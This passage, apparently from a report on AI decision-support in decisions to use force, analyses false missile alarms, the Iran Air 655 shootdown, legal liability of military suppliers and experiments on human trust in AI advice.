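Petrov's problem has a mathematical form. How far anyone should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as on how accurate the sensors are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

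P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability of an attack that day before any alarm (the prior, or base rate). The system detects a real attack with probability d, and raises a false alarm on a day without an attack with probability f. Suppose d is 99% and f is 1 in 1,000.

In calm times p might be one in a million. A million such days would include one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean an attack only about 0.1% of the time. In a severe crisis p might be 1 in 100. With equally accurate sensors, 10,000 such days would include 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 10 false alarms, so an alarm would mean an attack about 91% of the time.

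A second alarm is strong evidence if it comes from an independent source. If two sensors make errors for unrelated reasons, both will raise a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days. That is as rare as an attack in calm times, so the probability of an attack after two alarms is about 50%. But if both alarms depend on the same faulty input, they will go wrong together about once in 1,000 days, and the probability stays near 0.1%. The hypothetical system mistook dependent evidence for independent evidence when it counted one set of trains twice.

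In June 1980 SAC and the Pentagon both received false warnings from one NORAD device, so agreement between their screens would have been very weak evidence of an attack. A faulty chip put 2s into the messages at random, and the screens happened to disagree, which helped to expose the fault. The fault would have been harder to catch if the chip had put the same plausible number into every message.

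A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. Suppose that one sensor raises an alarm during the crisis and a second, independent and equally accurate, detects nothing. The second would miss a real attack only 1% of the time, so its result cuts the probability of an attack from 91% to about 9%. The American officers relied on this kind of check when they compared NORAD's messages with the sensors. A 9% chance of nuclear attack is still alarming, and the second sensor's result counts only after it has had time to detect the missiles.

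The real false-alarm rate was higher than the one in this example. There were four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about one every 137 days. NORAD staff also told Hart and Goldwater that faulty equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. NORAD had kept no record of such incidents before June 1980, so an officer doing this calculation could not have looked up f.

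### RYaN and the fear of a surprise attack

Someone also has to estimate the prior probability of an attack. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to help judge when a surprise American attack was becoming more likely. The model and the intelligence programme around it were called RYaN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, declassified in 2015.

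The model went into service in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen to reflect what Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70, and would consider it dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, received monthly reports based on the model.

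This score measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. Linking the two meant assuming that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively superior, and that assumption could not be tested with economic data. A bad year for the Soviet economy could lower the score and make an attack seem more likely, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model expressed something confusing as a number. It is unclear how much they relied on it. One partly censored passage suggests that Moscow would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the Board found no evidence of any plans based on the model.

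In 1981 the KGB also began a worldwide spying effort. The KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told an agency conference that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. Moscow asked its officers abroad for NATO's war plans, signs of mobilisation, and information on movements of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

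These requirements influenced what the stations reported. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Headquarters was therefore receiving reports shaped by its own fears as if they were new evidence.

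*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, adds that memories of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941 influenced the programme. An intelligence service with that history might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one attack. But a false alarm could itself lead to war, since Soviet doctrine favoured striking first if a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders had feared an attack, and it criticised US intelligence for confidently dismissing that possibility in 1984. It wanted analysts to set out several explanations and judge how likely each was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. CIA analysts, however, had written in a December 1983 paper, quoted by the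 National Security Archive, that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a clash soon. Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was.

### Who answered, and what changed

Hardly anyone seems to have been held personally responsible for these alarms. Hart and Goldwater blamed no individual and thought the system as a whole had worked, since people had caught the machines' errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objected that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting organisational failings. The evidence that the chip was at fault was also incomplete. Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

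Petrov, who had correctly judged the warning to be false, later said he received a reprimand for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm. If so, he is the only person known to have been disciplined over the incident.

No state had used force, so none was responsible for a wrongful attack, but the November alarm still caused a diplomatic dispute. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and US officials called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

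To prevent further false warnings, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added software to check outgoing messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data first under most conditions. Replacing the chip alone would have left most of the problem in place, because it also involved software, procedures and the flow of information between headquarters.

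In testimony four years later, GAO told Congress that the earlier false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", whereas Hart and Goldwater had flatly denied that the June alarms brought the country close to nuclear war. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of that testimony, notes that false events had continued.

The disagreement depends partly on how one interprets the starting of the bombers' engines. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that this only protected the bombers and was not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack. Soviet officers might have seen it differently. The National Security Archive recounts that journalists asked whether they might take an American alert as preparation for an attack and respond with an alert of their own. A US defence official could only hope that the Soviet system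 had equally good safeguards. Repairs at NORAD could not have removed this hazard, because it arose from the interaction between the two countries' warning systems.

Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

### What near misses cannot prove

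These cases are too few to show that human judgement is a dependable safeguard. The four threat assessment conferences and Petrov's alarm make five serious warnings. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, there would have been a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five ended peacefully. The record is therefore compatible with both a fairly safe system and a very dangerous one. There is also a selection effect, because an alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no historians to record it.

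Personal accounts are uncertain too. Petrov's story became widely known only years later, when people already knew he had been right. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) draws on a 1999 Washington Post report. No one can know what would have happened if Petrov had passed the warning on. The Board believed that at most three political leaders could authorise the use of Soviet nuclear weapons, perhaps with ten minutes to decide, so Petrov was an important check but probably not the last one.

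A famous story told by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is less certain. He recalled that an aide telephoned him at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 Soviet missiles, then called again to cancel the warning just before Brzezinski was due to wake the president. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, although that month's alarm came in the morning. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. The aide's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened at all.

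None of these systems used machine learning. NORAD's software followed written instructions, and specialists had built the RYaN model around factors they believed decisive. The false warning of June 1980 was unusually easy to reject because stray 2s that changed from screen to screen looked wrong to trained people. A model trained on real launches might make errors that look much more like an attack, as the test data did in November 1979. Officers would then have to depend even more on sensors that did not feed the model.

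## The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 and the claims that followed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, even though the ship's computers had the correct data. In the missile alarms of 1979 to 1983, by contrast, the computers gave false warnings and officers rejected them.

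The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once, but it could not identify their type. The crew had to make that judgement, so Aegis was a decision-support system for identifying aircraft, although it used no machine learning.

The shooting counts as a resort-to-force case because the United States claimed self-defence. Its navy had protected Kuwaiti tankers in the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States was not formally at war with Iran, and its ships followed peacetime rules of engagement. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action", and his government told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition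 on the Use of Force* that a state operation that physically harms people or property can be a use of force under the UN Charter, so even one missile can need this justification.

The downing of Flight 655 is still a borderline case of a resort-to-force decision, because the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats and a captain, not a head of government, made the decision. But the captain had to judge whether another state's aircraft was about to attack, and a leader warned of war has to make the same kind of judgment.

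### Seven minutes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the data Aegis recorded with the crew's memories. The two differed so much that he asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for help.

That morning an Iranian gunboat had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, approached the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. One of the cruiser's guns then jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the cruiser turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew worked at their displays.

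The table compares the recorded data with what the crew did and believed. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | Aegis data on Flight 655 | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Operators label it "unknown, assumed enemy", as their orders require for every aircraft from Iran |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 |
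| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | Officers tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this |
| 10:22 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet, climbing | Rogers lets the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Shortly afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
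| 10:24:05 | Just under 12 miles, more than 12,370 feet, climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner's silence made it seem more threatening. The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, which commercial aircraft were not expected to answer. It sent four more on the civilian distress frequency, but these did not clearly identify the aircraft being warned. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to that frequency.

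### Why the crew and the data disagreed

Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query to their transponders, which reply with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

His device listened for replies from one area at a time and did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had pointed it at the airport when the flight took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded a Mode II code for the flight. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft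 again and received only Mode III, but he still reported it as an F-14.

The same operator later reported that the aircraft was descending, which is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show live altitude. Smaller console readouts showed it as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, or had called out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes. The medical experts thought stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit his expectations, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

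Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Many of the crew were listening to one another on shared voice circuits, so their agreement may have been little stronger as evidence than one person's report. Their memories were also unreliable. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The ship's report that day repeated the figure.

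Rogers relied on the officer advising him on air threats, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named as Commander Lustig. Lustig had the correct altitude on his console, but he testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to colleagues he knew to be reliable.

The crew's error was almost the reverse of automation bias. Apart from one misleading code, it came from trusting colleagues over correct data from the machine. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. Human advisers therefore do not always act as a check on software, and can pass on an error that it would have corrected.

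Two operators on another American ship, USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as a civilian flight, and the ship's captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was emitting no military radar signals. But the Sides was about 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so a mistake by its captain would have put his own crew at less risk. His judgement did not help Flight 655, because he turned his attention to another aircraft.

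### Crew, display or mission

The US Department of Defense published Fogarty's findings with reviews by General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last false report might have been "pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance.

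Those who attribute the disaster to crew error under stress see the remedies as training, clearer reporting and better-qualified staff in the combat information centre. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given the usual air-defence post to a less experienced man. Crist thought this had removed a second check on reports. The officer beside Rogers was also handling radio messages to headquarters, which left him less time to assess the aircraft.

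If the display contributed to the error, the designers of Aegis share some responsibility. Fogarty and Crowe both found that Aegis had worked as designed, yet both recommended design changes. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, and a device that would keep receiving signals from the selected aircraft as it moved. Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" directly. A system can work as designed and still need changes, because an accurate altitude is of limited use if an officer has to look away from a battle and compare it with an earlier reading. Concluding that the equipment was sound and the crew mistaken would leave nobody responsible for how the two worked together, as in the autopilot certification that Elish criticised.

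A third explanation concerns why the ship was in the Gulf and what its orders assumed. The Ninth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, later observed that protecting Kuwaiti tankers in effect helped Iraq in its war with Iran. Judge Reinhardt wrote in the court's opinion that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters before the airliner took off, although the crew's first radio warning placed the ship in international waters. Fogarty also recorded the entry but did not treat it as a cause. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser on the grounds that it was the best available protection against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. He argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because its gunboats had started the fight and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it.

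On this wider view, the system includes the task force headquarters, air traffic control and the governments that chose the mission. It also includes the order to assume that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy, which left an airliner to show that it was civilian even though it might not hear the ship's radio warnings. Crist told his staff to correct that guidance. Better displays might have prevented this mistake, but the warship would still have been fighting beneath a civilian air route with minutes to identify each aircraft. The wider explanation is therefore the most useful for preventing similar accidents, though it makes it harder to decide who should be liable for this one.

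### Iran's claim against the United States

The United States argued that an honest mistake in self-defence need not make a state legally responsible. Other governments seemed to agree, including those of Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil. Iran called the downing a crime. The Security Council expressed distress and regret in Resolution 616 but did not condemn the United States.

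These reactions are some of the best evidence of how states treat mistaken self-defence, but they are weak evidence of settled law, because several of these governments were American allies and they were speaking in a political dispute. The ship had also been in combat for only a few minutes. A government that bombed its neighbour after studying a faulty AI forecast for a week could not count on the same sympathy.

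Iran took its claim to the International Court of Justice in May 1989 under two civil aviation treaties and a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The United States challenged the court's jurisdiction, but the judges never ruled on that objection or on the shooting itself, because the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to resolve this and other disputes. Of that sum, $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

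Individuals faced few consequences. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by any American sailor. Crist had issued an administrative censure to one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered him to withdraw it. Carlucci's memorandum was released with another copy of the file, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), in which the censured officer's name is blacked out. Rogers kept his command and in 1990 received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service as the ship's captain.

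The Flight 655 case does not fit Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, because the Pentagon cleared both the captain and the machine and put most of the blame on Iran.

### The families' claims against the makers of Aegis

Relatives of the dead also sued in American courts. In 1989 Judge Tashima dismissed *Nejad v. United States*, a claim by the families of four passengers against the government and 12 defence contractors. Other relatives took their case to the Ninth Circuit on appeal. Its ruling in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) remains the main decision on whether the makers of Aegis could be liable.

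The relatives accused the government of operating the Vincennes negligently, and companies including General Electric and RCA of designing Aegis defectively. Reinhardt wrote that courts can sometimes review military operations, but that the government had not consented to this kind of suit. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against the United States, but not claims arising from the combatant activities of its armed forces in time of war. The court held that this exception applied even though Congress had not declared war.

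The same few minutes therefore counted as peacetime self-defence under the navy's rules and as wartime combat under the Tort Claims Act. The two classifications are consistent because the rules serve different purposes. But the combat classification meant that an American court could not compensate the families for what the United States called an accident.

The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for the exception. The threat of damages normally encourages care, but Congress would not want sailors to hesitate in battle when boldness might be necessary. War also harms many innocent people, and the judges saw little sense in compensating only those who could prove negligence. Finally, they doubted that the public would want to punish its own forces for errors in combat.

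The courts then extended this protection to the manufacturers. They reasoned that if the navy owed no duty of care to the people it fired at, allowing a claim against the maker of its weapons would impose that duty indirectly. As a result, no court decided whether the displays were defective, even though Fogarty and Crowe had both recommended changing them.

### What protects suppliers now

American suppliers have another defence, which the Supreme Court created six days before the shooting. In the US Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, the father of a drowned Marine pilot blamed the design of a helicopter's escape hatch, which opened outwards. The government's contract required it to open that way. The court ruled that a supplier is protected from such a claim if it meets three conditions:

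- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The justices reasoned that the government could not be sued for its own choice of design. If its suppliers could be sued for that choice, they would refuse the work or raise their prices, and taxpayers would pay. The justices added the third condition because a supplier might otherwise hide a danger to protect its contract.

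According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, lower courts then considered whether the same reasoning let contractors invoke the combatant-activities exception. Some gave broad protection to companies working with the military in war zones.

In April 2026, the US Supreme Court rejected this broad protection by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case arose from a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked under Fluor, a military contractor, and an army investigation found that the company had failed to supervise him. A wounded soldier sued the company. The majority held that federal law did not block his claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

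Justice Alito objected that a trial would lead a jury to judge military decisions. Fluor would probably blame the army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, and its lawyers might demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders. A supplier of warning software could likewise respond to a lawsuit by blaming the government for relying on the warning.

The majority in *Hencely* did not mention *Koohi*, so the ruling's effect on weapons makers is uncertain. A supplier could still argue that the military decided to fire. The victims could reply that their complaint is about a design choice the military never made. *Hencely* strengthens that reply, but no court has yet applied it to a case like Flight 655.

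AI suppliers may find the older *Boyle* defence difficult to use. The US Supreme Court repeated that it would generally not cover a stock product, or a defect in something the government's specifications did not cover. In the Court's example, if the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A ministry buying a warning model might similarly specify how many launches it must detect, while the developer chooses the training data and nobody chooses the model's individual learned parameters. An ordinary commercial chatbot would look even more like a stock product. The defence would be stronger if officials had approved the feature at issue, such as the alert threshold, after the developer had explained its risks.

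A supplier that lost immunity could be sued, but victims would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a different approach. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it under certain conditions.

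The directive has no general exemption for military products, unlike the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its liability rules can therefore apply to military software in principle. Under those rules, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage, so a supplier could not escape liability just by pointing to the official who acted on its warning.

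Before relying on the directive, a foreign victim would have to establish that the law of an EU country governs the claim. Lawyers could dispute whether software built for one ministry had been placed on the market, and what level of safety people can expect from a tool meant for war. Developers may also be able to use a version of the "state of the art" defence that Walker-Munro and Assaad described. The directive does not exclude military software, but until courts rule on such a case, it is unclear whether it protects people harmed by that software.

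### Does immunity make suppliers less careful?

The economic case against immunity is that it weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clearer display would cost $2 million and remove a 1 in 50 chance of an accident that would cost its victims $200 million. The change would prevent an expected loss of $4 million, twice its cost, so it is worth making. A company that had to pay the victims would have a reason to make it, but one with immunity would do so only if the customer asked or if it feared losing future sales.

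The reasoning in *Boyle* partly answers this. The military can ask for the display, test it and refuse to buy anything worse. It also knows more than a jury about how much a safer design might reduce speed or range. The concern about prices has some early support too. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected defence contractors to reconsider their approach to risk and their contract prices after *Hencely*. But if companies reconsider risk because they might be sued, that also supports the claim that immunity had made them think about it less.

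This answer works best when the customer bears the cost of an accident. Under *Koohi* the navy was also immune, so neither the buyer nor the seller had to pay foreign victims through the courts. The United States did pay in 1996, but under a diplomatic settlement that cost the makers of Aegis nothing. Diplomacy, public criticism and professional conscience can still lead to improvements. The navy's leaders recommended better displays within weeks of the shooting without a court order, but 290 people had already died.

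The courts' worry about hesitation in battle is more convincing for sailors than for engineers. Rogers had less than five minutes to deal with the aircraft, while the designers of Aegis had years to consider how its displays would work in a fight. Developers of software that advises leaders on war can likewise choose data or alert thresholds carefully without slowing a decision made years later.

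Nobody has shown how large the effect on safety would be, and partial liability could create new problems. Under *Hencely*, some American soldiers can sue contractors, but *Koohi* may still bar foreign civilians from suing weapons makers. If that division lasts, the supplier of a warning system might have to pay when it misses an attack on American troops but not when a false alarm kills people abroad. The supplier would then have a financial reason to make the system too sensitive.

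## Experiments on trust in AI advice

The crew of the Vincennes believed one another rather than the correct data on their screens. The analyst behind the Chinese ship incident made the opposite mistake by trusting a chatbot that was wrong. Inquiries cannot show how common either mistake is, because they cover only cases that ended badly or nearly did. In an experiment, the researcher knows when the advice is wrong and can count how often people notice.

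Experimenters usually ask someone for a judgement, show them advice and let them change their answer. The table shows the four possible results, with invented numbers for two officers. Each receives 100 recommendations that contradict their first answer to a yes-or-no question, and 70 of the recommendations are right.

| | Officer accepts the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (70 cases) | Correct use: A 65, B 49 | Under-reliance: A 5, B 21 |
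| Advice is wrong (30 cases) | Over-reliance: A 5, B 21 | Correct rejection: A 25, B 9 |

Both officers accept 70 recommendations, but A gets 90 answers right and B only 58. B accepts 70% of both the good and the bad advice, so B cannot tell them apart. B would have got 70 answers right by accepting everything. B's acceptance rate might still look like calibrated trust because it equals the software's reliability. An average acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of calibration, which depends on accepting advice in the right cases.

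Someone who follows a usually reliable forecast may have acted sensibly even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. A fair test of automation bias therefore needs cases in which the person could have seen the error.

### Nine countries and an aircraft task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five clear images and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten test images with some features hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer each one.

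After giving most of their test answers, participants saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants received no feedback on their test answers.

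Participants switched after 23% of recommendations. How often they switched after AI advice depended partly on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn scored by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, people with middle scores 25%, and people with the highest scores 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But the estimate for the highest scores is based on few people. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

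Other effects were modest. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points. People who got every practice image right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with just over 25% for people who got none right.

A switching rate cannot measure over-reliance, because it counts accepting good advice and accepting bad advice together. The advice was also right only about half the time, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. But the average participant scored 53% during practice, so many risked little accuracy by switching. Better evidence for the value of AI knowledge comes from people who did poorly during practice. The share of their switches that corrected an error, rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most.

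### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted the four outcomes separately, using only the easier images, which participants could check against a guide.

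When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in about 8% of cases and the public in about 18%. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. The 95% confidence intervals, 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. AI background had no significant effect in their model, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The academy also selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered in 2022. Better aircraft recognition could also explain the difference, since the cadets averaged 77% in practice and the public 52%. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly can reject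 wrong advice whatever they think of AI. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five images are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues' results on under-reliance are harder to interpret. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and their totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice. A participant who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected the advice. The 45% figure probably greatly exaggerates under-reliance, and it does not show that people are more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice.

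Under-reliance can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues use Flight 655 as their example, although they mistakenly credit Aegis with identifying the airliner. Their experiment left out a different kind of over-reliance, in which someone fails to act because the software raises no alarm, as a government might if its warning system missed an attack.

The two groups also reacted differently to what the researchers told them about testing. Cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as extensively tested and 4.6% of those from advisers described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust among the cadets. Outside an experiment, paying attention to testing is sensible because more testing usually means better advice, but in this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy.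 The cadets' trust was only as good as the information they received, and the same would be true of officials who relied on a supplier's assurance about peacetime tests.

### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States draws its generals and admirals. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to estimate the effect of each. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

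Civilian casualties had the largest effect on officers' trust, which was 0.31 lower (more than a full step) at the highest casualty level in the experiment than when there were two or fewer casualties. Trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise technology than for the least precise. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between people and machine. Fear of falling behind may lead governments to buy these tools, but it did not raise the officers' trust, which was about the same whether a rival such as China or an ally such as France had also adopted the technology.

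The study is weaker evidence about decisions to go to war than its title suggests. In its scenario, a large war was already under way and the US Army adopted a new technology against an equally powerful adversary. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, but the experiment did not test this. The officers also knew how many civilians had suffered and how far the technology had helped the mission, so their ratings may reflect approval after the event more than trust. The sample was also small. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the survey produced nearly one hundred high-quality responses and did not represent the US military as a whole.

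A companion survey of war-college officers, reported in Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, did compare battlefield and strategic uses. Trust in AI for strategic decisions was 18.8% below the baseline when machines oversaw the decisions and 10.5% below it when humans did. Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it, so some felt that the military should adopt tools they did not expect to be reliable. Distrust among users may therefore do little to stop a government from installing a poor system.

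Lushenko gave the same kind of survey he had given senior officers to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets, by contrast, tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans. The two surveys of cadets asked different questions, but their results make it risky to generalise about the military from one academy.

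### How much of the decision is the person's own?

Trust affects liability because someone who relies heavily on a tool contributes less to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure that contribution. They distinguish causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to an outcome, from legal liability and from the duties that come with a job. Their measure covers only the first:

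Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is what the person does and Y is what the aid recommends. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible action by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do before the aid's output is known, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is zero if the person always copies the aid, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if their choices have no connection with its output.

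Suppose a warning system labels half of all events as threats, and a duty officer agrees with 90% of its labels of each kind. The officer's own reports are also half "threat" and half "no threat", so H(X) is 1. Once the label is known, there is a 90% chance that the officer will agree and a 10% chance that they will not:

H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The officer's share is therefore about 47%, much higher than the 10% of labels the officer rejects, because even occasional disagreement makes the final report much harder to predict. An officer who agreed with 99% of the labels would have a share of about 8%.

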